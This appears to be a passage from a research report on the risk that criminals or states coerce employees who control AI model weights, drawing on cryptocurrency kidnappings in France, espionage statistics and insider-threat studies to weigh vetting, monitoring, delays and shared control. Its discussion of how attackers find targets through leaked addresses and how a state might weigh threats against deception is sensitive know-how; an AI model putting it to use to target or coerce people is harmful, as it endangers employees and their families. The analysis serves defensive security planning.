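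Attackers have increasingly targeted relatives. Garcia (2026) describes an attack at the end of 2024 in which a gang allegedly doused an influencer's father in petrol, forced him into the boot of a car and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency. Chainalysis estimates that 25 to 30 per cent of attacks worldwide were aimed at relatives or acquaintances by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021. In France the share was over 40 per cent.

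Attackers seeking one person's coins have also held whole families captive. On 8 January 2026, five men held a couple and their three children at home near Le Mans for 40 minutes to get an access code (Loupia, 2026, *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto*). In April, intruders in north-western France tied up a mother, her two children and two grandparents for hours and forced a transfer of about $820,000. By then the attacks had spread from Paris to cities such as Strasbourg, Marseille and Nantes, and to small towns with no earlier cases.

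By the middle of 2026, French police had arrested about 200 people in such cases, including several dozen minors, and courts were holding 75 suspects in custody before trial. Some investigations took most of a year. Police detained seven people over the Le Mans case in November, more than ten months after the attack. That month they also arrested a man over a March home invasion in Le Chesnay, near Paris, in which a couple lost about €900,000 (Rahmoune (2026), in *Crypto : un homme interpellé pour un home jacking à 900 000 euros*).

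Arrests have limited effect when the organisers stay out of reach. Moroccan police detained a suspected organiser of several kidnappings in June 2025, but CertiK found no fall in attacks afterwards. In September 2026, French police arrested four people suspected of ordering attacks on cryptocurrency holders. Three of them had allegedly run the network from prison (Loupia, 2026, *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies*). Organisers may expect little punishment even in a country where police catch many of the attackers.

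In July the French government announced a plan based on intelligence work, a network of experts and better police coordination, according to Bayard (2026) in *Crypto-kidnappings : la France annonce une contre-attaque plus ambitieuse*. It is too early to judge the plan from the available counts. CertiK's worldwide monthly totals had already fallen below the previous year's in May and June, and CertiK thinks the drop could reflect police pressure, better security or late reporting.

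Insurance Journal's *Crypto Crime Escalates With Kidnappings, Cons and Human Coercion* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency exchanges, where people buy and sell coins, are protecting their executives, and that many prominent speakers at a Las Vegas conference brought bodyguards. These measures protect the industry's most visible people, but many of the French victims were relatives of such people or ordinary investors.

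### Leaked addresses

Attackers need to know who owns coins and where they live. In France, some of this information may have come from the tax office. A tax employee in Bobigny, near Paris, allegedly used internal software to compile files on cryptocurrency specialists, prison guards and a judge, then passed the files to criminals (CryptoSlate's *Insiders sell government crypto database to violent home invaders*). Chainalysis says the files on wealthy holders included addresses, telephone numbers and tax records. According to Crystal Intelligence, police detained an official in June 2025 after investigators traced unauthorised searches in the tax administration's systems.

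Chainalysis considers this leak the most likely cause of the surge. It notes that attacks became more frequent after January 2026, when the authorities made the case public and Waltio, a cryptocurrency tax-reporting company, disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users. The timing alone is weak evidence, because the official allegedly took the files in 2024 and buyers could have used them long before the surge. TechStory also reported that the authorities had not officially tied her to specific attacks on cryptocurrency holders. CertiK points to other large French breaches, including one at the agency that issues identity documents, which exposed data on up to 19 million people. CertiK could not determine how often attackers used information from insiders.

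A leak could still explain why French attacks became both more frequent and less successful. A stolen list gives criminals many more names, but it may be out of date or wrong about how much each person can transfer. An AI company therefore doesn't immediately end the danger to someone by removing their access to the weights. A former keyholder's name and old address can stay on a stolen list for years, and another family may now live at that address.

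In *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach*, Abramova and Böhme (2023) surveyed ordinary customers whose details had leaked from Ledger in an earlier breach, and asked about harms including physical threats. Ordekian and colleagues cite this survey as part of the evidence that a minority of cryptocurrency users have received physical threats after data leaks. One of their interviewees called the identity records that exchanges must collect "a shopping list for criminals".

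An AI company's list of keyholders would be similarly useful to an attacker, especially alongside home addresses from payroll, travel or delivery records. The company can store the list separately from the address records, limit who can search them and log each search. Investigators in the French case used such logs to trace the official. But an employer can't control all access to its employees' addresses, because tax offices hold them too.

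### National crime rates as a guide

France would not count as a high-extortion jurisdiction on these figures, since the threshold suggested earlier was one ransom kidnapping per 100,000 residents. At the rate the interior minister gave for the first half of 2026, France would have 154 attacks over the full year, or about 0.2 per 100,000. French police also make arrests in many of these cases.

A holder's own risk can be far higher than the national rate, because that rate includes tens of millions of people whom attackers have no reason to target. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals could identify 500,000 people in France as cryptocurrency owners, and that all 154 attacks were on these people or their families. The yearly rate would be about 31 per 100,000, slightly above the rate of all recorded kidnappings in South Africa. A group of 40 of these people would have about a 1.2 per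 cent chance of at least one attack in a year.

Mexico, which meets both conditions for a high-extortion jurisdiction, does not appear in CertiK's country figures for 2024, 2025 or the first half of 2026. Colombia is also missing from the figures for 2024 and 2025. Their absence is poor evidence that cryptocurrency holders are safe there, because victims may keep quiet, police may record an attack as an ordinary kidnapping, and compilers may miss news in Spanish. But differences in reporting alone don't easily explain France's position, since the French government's count also shows a serious problem.

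Dubai offers another reason not to rely on policing. Lopp had recorded nine attacks there by mid-2025, most involving large in-person trades, and found that police had caught the attackers every time. Those arrests did not prevent the killing of a couple elsewhere in the United Arab Emirates a few months later. Anyone choosing where to place keyholders should therefore consider how easily criminals could identify them, as well as how much crime there is.

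### Delays and shared control

The best direct evidence that delays can work comes from two cases in Ordekian and colleagues' news data. Attackers forced the victims to start transfers through exchanges that held payments for 24 hours, and the victims alerted the exchanges in time to stop the transfers. The study doesn't report how many times a delay failed, so these cases don't show how often delays work.

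A 24-hour delay would have outlasted the 40-minute attack near Le Mans. The Balland kidnapping lasted longer, so the delay would have helped only if someone else had stopped the payment. In April 2026, kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days. Chainalysis classes 52 per cent of the attacks in 2026 as kidnappings and 37 per cent as home invasions, though it notes that other compilers would count some of those kidnappings as home invasions. A company that sets a waiting period for weight exports should therefore assume that a gang may hold someone for several days, and give people outside the gang's control the power to cancel the export.

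Authorities have also reduced losses by freezing money after payment. The family in the Malaysian case reportedly paid 3 million USDT, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar, and the authorities froze and recovered 2.46 million, or 82 per cent. AI companies have no equivalent way to freeze stolen weights.

Cryptocurrency owners can also share control through a multi-signature wallet, which releases coins only with signatures from a set number of keys, such as two out of three. Ordekian and colleagues recommend these wallets partly because victims could credibly say they cannot transfer the coins alone. CertiK recommends combining them with payment limits and approvers in different places. Lopp, whose company sells multi-signature wallets, also recommends them.

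No one appears to have compared attacks on people who share control of their coins with attacks on people who don't. The share of victims who pay has fallen, but this can't replace such a comparison because the attackers and victims have changed too. Ordekian and colleagues found no relationship between a victim's security awareness and the chance of attack, but they did too few interviews to rule one out. The argument for shared control rests mainly on logic. Someone who holds one of two required keys cannot send the coins alone, however badly an attacker hurts them.

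Shared control can fail if the attackers can reach the other approver. Splitting the keys between a couple offers little protection against a gang that takes over their house. An approver in another city is harder to reach, but may still approve the payment after seeing a video of an injured friend, much as the Bank of Ireland employee's colleagues helped him collect the cash.

### Victims who could not pay

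Securing cryptocurrency does not necessarily protect the person who holds it. In October 2025, kidnappers lured Roman and Anna Novak to a meeting in Hatta, in the United Arab Emirates, and tortured them, hoping to get access to $500 million. According to CertiK, the kidnappers killed both after finding far less in the wallets than they expected. Even perfect technical security would not have helped them, because the attackers overestimated how much the couple had.

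Schelling's argument that people who visibly cannot comply make poor targets does not hold for such misinformed attackers. Cryptocurrency owners also have trouble publicizing their arrangements, because doing so reveals to criminals that they own coins. An AI company, however, can publish its approval rule without naming any keyholder.

Refusal has not reliably stopped the violence either. Lopp describes a man in New York whose captors tortured him for two or three weeks in 2025. He gave them nothing and eventually escaped. Danylo Kuzmin, a 21-year-old in Vienna, complied, but his attackers killed him in December 2025 after taking about $200,000 from his wallets. These cases are extreme and most victims survive, but no rule about whether to comply can guarantee a victim's safety.

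Of the recent attempts, 26 per cent ended in payment, but many of the other 74 per cent still put someone through a kidnapping or a home invasion. A company that measured its defences only by whether its model weights stayed secure would count every such attack on its employees as a success.

### Differences between coins and weights

A thief can spend coins almost at once, but needs a buyer or a lot of computing power to profit from weights. The number of attacks on cryptocurrency holders therefore probably overstates how often ordinary gangs would try to get weights. It is much less useful for predicting what states would do, because they could use the weights themselves. Ordekian and colleagues found more attacks in 2018 and 2021, around peaks in bitcoin's price, so attempts on AI companies might increase if stolen models become easier to sell or use.

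Weights also take longer to move than cryptocurrency. Sending a billion dollars in bitcoin takes no more data than sending ten dollars, so cryptocurrency owners have to add delays themselves, whereas a leading model's size already slows down copying. If an AI company lets one person export a whole model quickly, it gives up much of this advantage.

An employee threatened for model weights may give in sooner than a cryptocurrency owner, especially to protect a child, because the employee loses nothing they own, while the owner may lose their life savings. But an employer can keep the employee from having sole control of the weights, watch for unusual transfers and help the family. Many cryptocurrency owners have to arrange these protections themselves, so their losses are a poor measure of what a well-run company could prevent.

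Some AI employees may also be attacked for their own money, as cryptocurrency holders are. A gang could target an engineer known to have become rich from company shares. Splitting access to the model weights would not deter a gang that wants only money.

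## Coercion by states

The gangs described so far mostly wanted money. Unlike a gang, a state that wants model weights can arrest people, stop them from leaving the country and legally require them to help its intelligence services. But states can also get secrets by paying or deceiving people, and American espionage cases suggest that they usually do.

### Threats of violence

Russia allegedly coerced Ukrainian intelligence officers by threatening their families, but RAND does not say how many it coerced or how many refused. Russia has held parts of Ukraine since 2014, so some officers probably had relatives living within its reach. An engineer in California whose whole family lives nearby is harder to threaten this way, because a foreign state would have to send or hire someone to carry out the threat.

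During Myanmar's coup on 1 February 2021, soldiers seized data centres and ordered telecom technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, the New York Times reported. The soldiers also cut some wires without knowing what they connected. The army wanted to stop people communicating, not to copy data, so the case resembles sabotage more than theft. But it shows that armed men can control a system they don't understand by threatening someone who does.

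RAND considers a military takeover fairly easy for a state, but expects it to have an enormous cost and probably provoke retaliation. That reasoning best fits an attack on another country's facility. Myanmar's army was seizing buildings in its own country and had no need to hide this.

### Pressure on relatives at home

Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist, worked in Washington for Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. In 2018 she told a US congressional commission that the Chinese authorities had detained more than 20 of her relatives in Xinjiang, apparently because of her reporting, but she kept working.

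Hoja's case shows that this kind of pressure can fail even when the state carries out its threat. It may work better on a keyholder, because Hoja could publicise what had happened, and giving in would have meant visibly abandoning her work. A keyholder could comply in secret, and the state could warn them that telling anyone would make things worse for their family.

A company can do little to protect an employee's relatives if they live in the country behind the threat. It can offer an engineer's family a safe house in San Francisco, but not in Xinjiang. The local police, who would normally help a victim of extortion, may be making the threat themselves. So *q*, the employee's estimate in the earlier model of the chance that the attacker will carry out the threat, stays high whatever the company promises.

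### Detention and exit bans

An exit ban stops someone from leaving a country without imprisoning them. The person may learn of it only at the airport. In June 2018, China barred two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from leaving after they arrived to visit family. They said the authorities were using them to force their father, a former bank executive accused of fraud, to return to China. They could not go home until September 2021.

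Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen, two American academics, found 128 cases of China barring foreigners from leaving the country between 1995 and 2019, 29 of them involving Americans. Many such bans arise from business disputes or criminal investigations, so the count does not measure attempts to get secrets. It probably also misses people who kept quiet in the hope of leaving sooner.

A government can keep an exit ban in place indefinitely, whereas the Northern Bank robbers, who were holding hostages, had to finish within about a day. A slow, multi-step process for exporting weights would therefore hinder a state less than a gang, but it would still give the company time to notice the attempt.

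Detention can also be brief. US border officers pressed the NASA employee into letting them search his work phone as he returned home from Chile. RAND also cites news reports that officials believed someone had copied the contents of the US commerce secretary's laptop during a visit to China in 2007. A company can reduce these risks by suspending keyholders' access while they travel and lending them devices that hold no credentials. Neither measure helps a keyholder who isn't travelling but whose brother or sister cannot leave another country.

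### Laws that compel cooperation

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, adopted in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need from organisations and citizens. The law sets no specific penalty for refusing to help, but Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and people's lawful interests. The protection this gives someone who refuses depends on whether they could realistically challenge the agency in court.

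Democracies also compel help, usually through companies. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government require telecommunications operators to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance, if a judicial commissioner approves. Under section 255, an operator and its staff "must not disclose the existence or contents of the notice" without permission. The Act deals with communications and was not written to obtain model weights, but an employee bound by such a secrecy rule could not warn colleagues in another country, even if the order conflicted with company policy.

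When a law requires an employee to help the state, refusing may bring punishment, and complying brings less guilt and no risk of prosecution at home. An employee may even see helping as a civic duty, in which case the law is not coercing them. There appears to be no public case of a government using such a law to make an individual employee hand over a foreign company's model weights.

RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power in domestic operations. Its feasibility scores are mostly based on a foreign state trying to steal the weights secretly, so they understate what a host government could do. This matters when a company decides where to place its keyholders.

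### What American espionage cases show

Intelligence officers often sum up the motives for spying as "MICE": money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. The list does not show how common each motive is.

The best public figures come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Defense Department. Its first study of Americans who spied against their own country, published in 1992, covered 117 people. The fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209. Most were convicted, but the total also includes people who defected, died before trial or received immunity, provided the evidence against them was clear.

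PERSEREC's coders worked mainly from press reports, books and other open sources. When someone had several motives, they ranked them as primary, secondary or tertiary. Herbig calls this ranking subjective, and notes that spies who have been caught tend to describe their motives in a flattering way. In the table, the three columns for separate periods count each person once, by their only or main motive. The last column counts each person under every motive that played any part, so one person can appear in several rows.

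| Motive | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) | Played any part, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 136 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 | 65 |
| Grievance, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 | 59 |
| Pleasing someone else | 5 | 7 | 7 | 40 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27 |

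Coercion was the only or main motive for five people (2.4 per cent of the total), all of whom began spying before 1980. It played some part for 11 people (5.3 per cent), seven of them in the earliest group and two in each of the two later groups.

Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. During the Cold War, communist governments could threaten relatives living behind the Iron Curtain, and recruiters could blackmail gay people by threatening to expose them. Both kinds of leverage largely disappeared after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989 and American attitudes to homosexuality changed. But the table shows that coercion was already nobody's main motive among those who began in the 1980s, while the Wall was still standing. This may be partly because the 1980s group included many young servicemen who tried to sell secrets on their own initiative.

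Counting volunteers also makes coercion look rarer than it is among the people whom foreign services approach. Of those who began spying after 1989, 60 per cent volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 per cent of the others, or only about 16 people, and family or friends recruited the rest. None of the 16 acted mainly because of a threat, but even if one in six such recruits were normally coerced, a group of 16 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including no coerced recruits.

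### Why these figures may understate coercion elsewhere

The database covers only American citizens, which is its most important limitation for AI companies. A Chinese or Russian citizen who works for an American AI company and has parents in their home country would not appear in it, however severely their government threatened them. Such an employee may also need that government to renew their passport, or may have to return if their visa expires. Leading AI companies recruit from all over the world, so the database omits some of the people a foreign state could most easily coerce.

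Many of the people in the database also held security clearances. Officials who grant clearances consider foreign ties and other sources of pressure, and may turn away applicants whom a state could easily threaten. AI companies that do not vet staff this way may employ more people with such ties.

The database also leaves out employees who reported a threat or refused to comply, because they committed no offence. It misses those who complied and were never caught. Investigators may have quietly helped some threatened employees, or used them to mislead the state that threatened them. Prosecuted cases, like the Irish police records of tiger kidnapping, are a poor sample of all attempts.

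On the other hand, some of the 11 cases may exaggerate the role of coercion, because people facing prison have a reason to say that someone forced them. Even so, few of the spies seem to have made such a claim successfully. The data are fairly good evidence that coercion was rare among known American spies, but weak evidence about foreign citizens working in the United States.

Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, 31 had foreign relatives, but coercion played any part in only two of the 67 cases. A company that treated every employee with family abroad as a suspect would wrong many people and make employees who are threatened less likely to report it.

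### The Palantir indictment

On 17 November 2026 a US federal grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, over the surveillance of employees at a Silicon Valley technology and defence company (Quinn, *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*, 2026). He is charged with conspiring to act as a foreign government's agent, acting as one without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking and identity-document fraud (US Department of Justice, *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia*, 2026). The department did not name the company, but Reuters and BBC News Russian identified it as Palantir, whose data-analysis software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia (Meduza, *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees*, 2026).

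Prosecutors say that people working for Russia recruited D'iu through Telegram, and that he entered the United States illegally from Mexico in the summer of 2026. He pleaded not guilty on 24 November, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026), and no court has tested the allegations.

Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, gives the fullest account of the court documents. D'iu's handlers allegedly sent him files on particular employees, including an executive. The files listed relatives, careers and home addresses, and assessed each person's "strengths and weaknesses". He allegedly visited homes to check who lived there, and investigators found that all four addresses in his handlers' messages belonged to employees. He is also accused of photographing employees' laptop screens in cafés and carrying equipment meant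 to collect data from their devices. It is unclear from the filings whether he obtained any data that way.

In September, D'iu allegedly followed a female employee by car for nearly 30 miles from the company's office while she tried to get away. She called the emergency services and found a police patrol car. The company gave police security footage that showed his rented car outside the office on earlier days and may show him trying to follow two other employees. When police first contacted him, he said he had wanted to ask her on a date. He then changed cars, left California on his handlers' orders and returned several weeks later. Police arrested him in October, according to *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* (Miller, 2026).

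The allegations describe surveillance and harassment rather than the coercion of an insider. Nothing made public suggests that D'iu or his handlers demanded access to the company's systems or threatened an employee to get it. D'iu told investigators that his handlers said they were targeting the company because it was helping Ukraine, and US officials described the operation as intimidation.

It is still relevant to AI companies, because someone planning to coerce a keyholder would want much the same information about addresses, relatives and weaknesses. The handlers could also have wanted this information for bribery, recruitment or harassment. A company may be unable to tell these purposes apart until someone makes a demand, so it should take surveillance of its staff seriously even when the person responsible has an innocent explanation.

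The operation was apparently cheap. D'iu allegedly received $45,000 in three equal cash payments, though this excludes equipment, travel and his handlers' time. The FBI said the case fitted a pattern in which Russian intelligence services increasingly use criminals and other "disposable agents" abroad. If police catch such an agent, the organisers lose little and remain out of reach, like the organisers of some attacks on French cryptocurrency holders.

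But cheap agents can attract attention. Investigators traced D'iu partly through internet searches made from accounts in his own name, and the car pursuit frightened an employee into calling the police. Such an agent might be adequate for intimidation but poor at secretly coercing someone over several weeks.

### Repression of critics abroad

Governments that threaten critics in other countries, a practice researchers call transnational repression, already have some of the people and methods they would need to threaten a keyholder. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, counted 1,219 physical incidents such as assaults, abductions, detentions and unlawful deportations between 2014 and 2024, and attributed them to 48 governments acting in 103 countries. The count excludes threats made from a distance and pressure on relatives in the home country, which are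 among the methods most likely to work on an engineer.

Most of the known victims are activists, journalists, former officials and members of persecuted minorities. Governments usually want to silence them or force them to return, and seldom to gain access to a system. The figures therefore show that many states are willing to coerce people abroad, but they do not measure how often states would do so to steal technology.

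In a 2025 indictment, the US Department of Justice charged Cui Guanghai, a Chinese national, and John Miller, a British national, with interstate stalking of a US resident for exercising his right to free speech, and with conspiring to smuggle American military technology to China. The technology charges concern buying and exporting equipment, and the department did not say that either man had coerced an employee. But if the allegations are true, a government can use the same people to harass critics and obtain technology.

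States can also hire people who have useful access or experience. In an earlier case, the US Department of Justice indicted five people, including a serving federal deportation officer and a retired federal agent working as a private investigator, over a scheme to silence critics of China. People in such jobs may be able to look up information that outsiders cannot, as the French tax official allegedly did. In another case, the department accused two Chinese nationals of overseeing and carrying out secret tasks in the United States for China's Ministry of State Security. These cases suggest that a state can reach someone abroad without sending trained officers.

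RAND also cites reports that China intimidates and coerces exiles and others around the world on an unparalleled scale. Its entry on extortion does not connect these reports to stealing data from an employer.

### Why a state might prefer deception or money

RAND argues that people without experience of intelligence work overestimate the need to threaten or openly bribe an employee, because a recruiter can tailor a false identity to the employee's beliefs. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down. Even an employee who reports the approach may name the wrong organisation. An employee who is threatened knows immediately that something is wrong.

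One of Herbig's cases shows how well deception and money can work together. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman, collected information for a contact in China. He befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped for a consulting job after retiring. Kuo paid for trips to Las Vegas and let Bergersen believe that the information was going to Taiwan, a US partner. Bergersen gave him secret information about American arms sales to Taiwan, even though he knew he could go to jail.

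Kuo also paid James Fondren, a retired air force officer who later returned to work for the government, between $800 and $1,500 for each paper he wrote. Fondren wrote 30 papers between 1997 and 2008, some of which included classified information, so he received at most $45,000 in total, the same amount D'iu allegedly received for a few months of surveillance. Hired agents may have made threats cheaper, but bribes can also be cheap.

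Of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1989, 68 per cent received no payment, some because the authorities caught them before they were paid and others because they acted out of loyalty. States have also recruited employees of technology companies. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics' accounts. He had received a luxury watch and cash.

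### When threats would be more attractive

A state that wants a particular company's weights may not find a volunteer with the right access, and the few people who could help may be well paid, careful and loyal. Threats then become more attractive, especially if one of those people has relatives in a country the state controls. The state's own police could question or detain the relatives, so it would not need to send anyone abroad or hire a gang.

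A state's main reason not to threaten employees is that they may report the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposure would cost the state $50 million in diplomatic damage and lost agents. If a threatened employee would report the approach 40 per cent of the time and a deceived employee 10 per cent, the expected cost of exposure is $20 million for the threat and $5 million for the deception. If the weights are worth $1 billion to the state, the threat justifies the extra $15 million only if it is at least 1.5 percentage points more likely to succeed than the deception.

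If employees feared for their relatives and reported only 15 per cent of threats instead of 40 per cent, the extra cost of exposure would fall to $2.5 million. To be worthwhile, a threat would then have to raise the chance of success by only 0.25 percentage points. For weights this valuable, diplomatic damage does little to deter threats unless it is much greater than in this example.

This calculation leaves out the company's response to a report. The company could suspend the employee's access, look for similar approaches to colleagues and tighten its controls, making the next attempt harder. A state that needed several more steps to get the weights could therefore lose more from this response than from any diplomatic protest. But if a single act would release the weights, a report made afterwards would be too late to help.

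Cheap agents also let a state make more attempts. If hired agents cut the cost of an operation from the $10 million in the earlier example to $1 million, the break-even chance of success would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A state might then approach many employees in the hope that one would give in, although the company would have another chance to discover the plan each time an approach failed.

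The evidence suggests that a hostile state is more likely to use deception or money than coercion against keyholders who live, travel and have family only in countries where it has little power. The American data are a poor guide for keyholders with close relatives under that state's control, and a company would be unwise to assume that coercion is rare in their case. A state may also change methods during a single case, as happens in the ports, where threats often follow offers of money.

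## Vetting, monitoring and protecting staff

Employers usually try to reduce insider risk by hiring trustworthy people and watching for signs that they have changed. Neither step does much to protect an honest engineer whose family is in danger. That engineer needs the family to be hard for a coercer to reach, and needs a way to ask for help without being punished. Researchers have studied these protections far less than vetting.

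### Background checks

A background check can expose a false identity, a criminal record or heavy debts, but it can't predict whom a gang will threaten next year. The British agency that became the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) examined 120 cases for its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013). Only 6 per cent of the insiders had joined their employer intending to abuse their access. Outsiders had recruited or exploited another 15 per cent after they joined, and 76 per cent had acted on their own initiative. Money was the main motive in 47 per cent of cases, and the published list of main motives did not include coercion. The study could include only insiders whose employers had detected them.

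A check at hiring therefore comes too early for most cases. At SL3, RAND adds extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. If a threat starts at a random moment and lasts three months, the chance that a screening will fall within it is about 50 per cent. For a two-day hostage-taking, the chance is about 1 per cent. Even a well-timed screening may find nothing, because a threatened employee may show none of the usual warning signs.

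Vetting is more useful against blackmail. If an employer already knows about an old conviction or a gambling debt and has accepted it, a coercer can no longer threaten to reveal it to the employer. But applicants will volunteer such things only if they believe they can still get the job.

### Polygraphs and integrity tests

Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that some security specialists advise AI companies to look into employees' backgrounds, social lives and finances, and even to use polygraphs, which record breathing, pulse and sweating while someone answers questions.

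*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council's review of the evidence on polygraphs, describes a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, with a fairly accurate test. The examiners can treat even mild reactions as suspicious, or only strong ones.

| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Innocent employees for each spy caught |
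|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | About 200 |
| To spare most innocent employees | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | About 20 |

The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening staff. The main problem, which affects any test for something rare, is the number of false alarms. If one employee in 1,000 were under threat, a polygraph set to catch most of them would produce about 200 false alarms for each real case. Spies have also beaten the test. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs while living far beyond his visible means.

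An employee whose child is in danger might well react strongly to polygraph questions, but so might a nervous colleague with nothing to hide. Most AI companies in the United States could not use the test, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting one, with narrow exceptions such as some investigations of theft.

The SL4 benchmark includes integrity tests, in which an employer secretly gives staff a chance to misbehave. RAND considers it unclear how well these tests predict behaviour, but notes that some forms deter misconduct. A fake bribe tests for greed or disloyalty, which matter little here, and faking a threat to an employee's family would be cruel. A better idea, from the SL3 benchmark, is for the security team to make suspicious approaches to staff and see whether they report them. Staff then practise what a company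 would want them to do under real pressure.

### Watching for changes in behaviour

Most research on warning signs is based on cases where the insider was angry or wanted money. In 2005 the US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published an *Insider Threat Study* of 49 cases of computer sabotage. Before the sabotage, about 85 per cent of the insiders had a grievance and 80 per cent had behaved in ways that worried someone. CERT has since collected more than 1,000 insider cases, mostly of fraud, sabotage and theft of company secrets.

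A company can't use these figures to estimate how many employees with a grievance never do any harm, because the study had no comparison group. The figures are also of little use for understanding coercion, since people can be coerced without having a grievance. RAND cites a US defence study that looked at cases where employees were convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of them, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest, but in the rest apparently nobody had.

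The most thorough monitoring applies to people who work with nuclear weapons and materials. Under the US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, supervisors, doctors and security officials review each person in a sensitive job every year. Staff take random drug and alcohol tests and must report anything about themselves or a colleague that could affect reliability. The military has a similar programme, which RAND uses as the model for people with direct access to weights at SL4. In 1975 the military programme removed about 5,000 of its roughly 120,000 people, according to Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University. Common reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, disciplinary trouble and poor mental health.

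Those removals show that the programme found many people with ordinary problems. There appears to be no published estimate of how many thefts or acts of sabotage either programme prevented, or how often either identified someone under threat. An engineer under an ongoing threat might sleep badly, miss work or seem frightened, and a supervisor who knows the engineer well could notice. But the supervisor would have almost no time to notice if a gang held the engineer's family overnight.

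Automatic monitoring of actions works better against coercion, because a system can flag an unusual request to copy a model without judging anyone's character. False alarms stay manageable if the company concentrates on keyholders. If a system wrongly flags each person on one working day in 1,000, monitoring 40 keyholders over a year of 230 working days would produce about nine false alarms, while monitoring 4,000 employees would produce 920. An alert protects the weights only if it arrives while someone can still stop the transfer, which depends on the technical controls in the next section.

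RAND recommends telling employees about the monitoring to deter theft. Telling them also lets a threatened employee explain, truthfully and believably, why the demand won't work.

### Making it safe to report a threat

Staff notice things that software cannot, but they often don't report them. In 2003 Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies studied this problem in *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, written for PERSEREC, the Pentagon research centre that built the espionage database. People in their focus groups were willing to report behaviour with an obvious link to spying. They were much less willing to report a colleague's drinking or debts, because they saw no clear connection with security and did not want to damage a career. Staff who are asked to report colleagues who seem frightened will also be reluctant unless they believe that reporting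 brings help.

Aviation offers better evidence that punishment keeps people quiet. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report most mistakes confidentially and without penalty. Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control service, wrote that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The new system accepted more kinds of report, so the totals exaggerate the change. Both systems required controllers to report aircraft flying too close together, and those reports rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

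The threefold rise after the rules changed is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in one country. Unlike an employee who reports a threat, a controller who reports a mistake does not risk revenge. As noted earlier, lenient treatment helps more against blackmail over a small breach than against a threat of violence.

RAND's benchmarks are more lenient about lost devices than about compromised employees. At SL2, reporting a lost device should be "very easy and blameless". At SL3, the company may warn employees that it will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files or systems, even when it results from negligence. The warning may deter a thief, but if an engineer copies one file as a favour and is then blackmailed over it, the threat of prosecution is a strong reason to stay silent.

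A company can keep most of the deterrent by being lenient only with staff who report a threat before the weights leave. It can promise not to dismiss them, even if they have to admit a minor breach, and still punish anyone who conceals a threat. This keeps *K*, what an employee stands to lose by complying in the earlier model, high while reducing what they stand to lose by asking for help. The promise must cover only minor breaches, or staff could use it to excuse serious ones.

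The Human Reliability Program's rules allow managers to take someone off sensitive work immediately as a precaution, but the removal alone is not grounds for cutting that person's pay or benefits. An AI company could likewise suspend a threatened keyholder's access while keeping them on full pay. It should do this quietly and have an ordinary explanation ready, because a coercer who notices the suspension may guess that the employee has reported the threat.

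The company should admit that its promise cannot stop prosecutors from charging an employee, as they charged one of the Northern Bank officials. But the company can pay for an independent lawyer from the first conversation and give investigators its own account of the threat. Staff will also judge the promise by how the company treats people in other disputes. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information, according to *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026). The dismissals may have been fair, and nothing suggests a link to coercion, but an engineer who has broken a confidentiality rule under pressure could easily expect the same treatment.

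The NPSA's "It's OK to Say" campaign encourages staff to speak up about worrying behaviour at work, partly so that colleagues in difficulty get support. US rules require people with security clearances to report attempts at blackmail or coercion. An AI company can impose a similar duty by contract, but the Irish banks' experience suggests that staff may ignore it unless they trust the response.

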